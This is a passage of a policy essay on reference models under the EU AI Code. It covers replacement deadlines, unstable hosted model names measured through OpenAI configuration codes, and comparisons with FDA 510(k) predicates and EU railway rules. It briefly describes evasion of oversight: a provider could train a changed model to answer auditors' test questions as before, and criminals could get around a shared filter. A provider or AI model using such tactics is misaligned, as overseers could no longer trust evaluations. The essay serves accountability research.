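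The Code covers most of these causes. Its examples of grounds for updating a Model Report include incidents, better evaluation methods and developments that undermine earlier tests. The developer must also consider how likely its mitigations are to become less effective.

These rules depend on somebody noticing a problem, because few references get a scheduled check. An old, unchanged model is exempt from the six-monthly updates and may go longest without a review, even as attacks and testing methods improve. Developers must review their overall safety framework at least once a year and could re-examine each reference then, but that review mainly concerns their procedures.

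### Six months to replace a lost reference

A developer has six months to replace a lost reference or complete the work it skipped, and Appendix 2 does not require it to withdraw the released model in the meantime. The appendix does not specify whether the six months begin when the problem arises or when the developer learns of it. At the pace of Anthropic's releases in 2026, a developer might replace the released model before the deadline.

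Other duties can apply much sooner. Under Measure 4.2, a developer must restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if the model's risks are no longer acceptable, or if the developer can foresee that they soon won't be. Suppose the reference failed because criminals found a way around a filter that the new model also uses. The developer then has good reason to doubt the new model too, and can't use the six-month period to justify leaving it unchanged. The developer must also repeat the full assessment within a reasonable time if the incident materially undermines its reasons for accepting the new model's risk. Since the model has lost its basis for the exemption, that assessment arguably has to include external evaluators.

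The delay does less harm if the new model does not share the fault. For example, if the reference became unsafe because of a tool for controlling laboratory equipment, and the new model lacks that tool, the developer can reasonably keep the new model on the market while looking for another reference.

If the Code did permit chains, the loss of one reference could undermine every later model that depended on it. The rule mentions only the model that the developer compared directly with the lost reference. On the most generous reading, a developer could take six months to deal with each model in turn, or two and a half years for a chain of five.

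### Checking that the reference is still the same model

A developer can also lose track of its reference by changing it. Customers access a hosted model, one that runs on the company's servers, by name, and the company can change the parameters, filters, tools or standing instructions behind that name without telling anyone. For instance, OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025 under the existing name GPT-4o.

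Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that outsiders should be able to verify which system a safety claim is about. They call a name i stable over a set of occasions C if

r(i; c) = s for every occasion c in C,

where r(i; c) is the configuration that a user reaches through the name on occasion c, and s is one fixed configuration. If the name is not stable, the claim may be true of the model that someone tested, but nobody can tell whether it applies to the model people use now. They cite reports from December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. It remained unclear which version had produced the images and which version xAI released to fix the problem.

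Ristea and Mavroudis tested how stable model names are in practice, using a code that OpenAI attached to each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 of these codes by repeatedly sending the same request, with the same settings, to six model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and the most common code for any name made up at most 18.8% of its answers. Four of the names included a date that was supposed to fix the version, but these still returned between 37 and 163 different codes.

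They concluded that the codes cannot serve as a stable reference. OpenAI has not published exactly what the codes mean, and a different code may reflect only a different machine or a software update, so the result does not show that the models became more dangerous or even that their parameters changed. Still, an outsider who sees 163 codes under one dated name can't tell which changes matter.

Ristea and Mavroudis propose two remedies. In the first, the provider runs the model inside protected hardware that signs each answer and certifies the exact configuration behind it. An auditor can check the signature without seeing the model's parameters. This method can detect even deliberate, hidden changes, but it is expensive, needs the provider's cooperation and fails if the provider controls the whole certification system. In the second, outsiders regularly send the model test questions and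 look for changes in its answers. This doesn't need the provider's help, but a provider that recognised the questions could train a changed model to answer them as before. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore suggest keeping some of the questions secret and replacing them over time.

A developer comparing its own models has an easier task because it has the files. When it assesses a reference model, it could keep a copy of the parameters, filters, instructions and tools, and record a hash of each file (a short code that changes if the file does). The AI Office could later use the hashes to confirm that the developer had used the same files in its comparison. Neither this record nor certified hardware would show whether the reference model was still safe, or whether a change since the assessment was material.

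### Medical devices based on earlier devices

Other industries have relied on comparison for much longer. Under its 510(k) procedure, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a new medical device if it is substantially equivalent to a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on the market. More than 3,000 devices a year reach the market this way, according to RAPS (2023).

The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review requested by the FDA, criticizes this procedure. All predicates trace back to devices on sale before a 1976 law, and nobody had systematically assessed whether those devices were safe and effective. A clearance therefore showed only that a new device was as safe as its predicate. The committee recommended replacing the procedure because it could not become a real test of safety while equivalence remained the standard.

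In fiscal years 2005 to 2007, the FDA found 99.5% of devices with new technology equivalent to their predicates. It had no way to trace the history of its clearances, so an unsafe device could go on serving as a predicate until somebody identified and removed it. The committee thought that long use of the older devices gave at least some confidence in them, but that the available data were too poor for firm conclusions. It did not claim that many devices were unsafe, and it saw no public health crisis.

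*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* suggests how many devices can descend from an untested ancestor. It identified 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two were older than the 1976 law, and one of these, Mersilene Mesh, had 183 descendants. The FDA's database had no summary of the evidence for six others. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without details and included no clinical data.

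The clearest evidence of inherited risk comes from *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), a study in the medical journal JAMA. It covered 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. The FDA reserves this class for faults likely to cause serious harm or death. Of the 127 devices whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44.1%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices based on a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as matched devices without a recalled predicate (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40). Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had themselves served as predicates for 265 newer ones.

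Part of this difference may come from device type, since some types are riskier and matching may not fully correct for that. Recalled predicates also explain only a small share of all recalls. RAPS reports a companion study of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, which also counted less serious recalls. Only 6.1% of the 4,007 recalled devices cited a recalled predicate.

Recall figures also don't show that full review makes devices safer. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that 97% of recalled devices had come through 510(k), but that devices with the more demanding premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall. The FDA requires that approval for high-risk devices, which probably explains much of the higher hazard. A fair test would compare similar devices that went through different procedures.

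In the US, manufacturers can't use a device as a predicate if the FDA took it off the market, but they still can if its own maker withdrew it, according to Krumholz, who co-wrote the JAMA study (Yale Daily News, 2023). The Code is stricter. If a company withdraws a model because it is dangerous, there are reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable, so the model can't be a safe reference.

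### Railway systems that would still pass today

The railway rules in Regulation 402/2013 (European Union, 2013) are stricter about old references. A railway company that makes a significant change can show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised rules, estimating the risk directly, or comparing the changed system with a similar one. A system can serve as the reference only if it has proven safe in use and "would therefore still qualify for approval" in the country concerned. Its functions, connections to other systems and operating conditions must also be similar to those of the changed system.

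Where the new system differs from the reference, the company has to show that the new system is at least as safe, using another reference or one of the other two methods. If the company can't show this, it must add safety measures. A successful comparison lets the company do less work on identifying hazards, but an independent body still has to assess how the company managed the risks.

The regulation also addresses drift. When a company decides whether a change is significant enough to need this process, it must consider all recent safety-related changes it had judged insignificant. Five small changes to a signalling system could therefore trigger the full process even if none would alone.

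| | European Code for AI | US medical devices (510(k)) | EU railways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an older product serve as a reference without a full assessment? | Yes, if it was on the market before 10 July 2025 | Yes, including devices from before 1976 | Only if it has proven safe in use and would still qualify for approval |
| Who checks the comparison before release? | The developer | The FDA | An independent assessment body |

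### How far these comparisons apply to AI

The grandfathered models of July 2025 resemble the medical devices of 1976 in that regulators needed a starting point and accepted products already on sale. The risk of inherited faults is also similar, because developers often reuse training data, methods and filters. However, a developer under the Code must run its own tests on the new model, while a 510(k) clearance generally requires no direct evidence of safety or effectiveness. Developers under the Code must also revisit a released model when its reference model stops being a valid reference.

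Experience in use is much weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a railway signalling system, which may run for decades under similar conditions. A leading AI model may have a successor within months. If catastrophes happen independently and at a constant rate, a year without one rules out only rates above about three a year, at 95% confidence. A model's clean record therefore provides almost no reassurance about pandemics, though it may be some evidence about common harms such as bad medical advice.

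A general-purpose model also has no fixed function to compare. Engineers can list what a signal has to do, but customers find new uses for a model after release, and attackers look for new ways to misuse it. Unlike a mesh that harms a patient by failing, a model can do harm while working as intended, for example by helping a criminal. Similarity in design therefore supports a weaker conclusion about AI than about a single-purpose device.

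Developers could still adopt the two main railway rules. Before each comparison, they would ask whether the reference would pass a full assessment today, and retest it with current attacks and elicitation methods. They would also add up every change since the last fully assessed model. Automated tests would make much of this easy, but deciding whether the reference would still pass might require experts to repeat some of their earlier work.

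Faults are easier to correct in a hosted model than in a medical implant, because the developer can repair or withdraw the model for every user at once. The developer can't do this for copies that users have downloaded, so before releasing a downloadable model, it should re-examine the reference model it was compared against.
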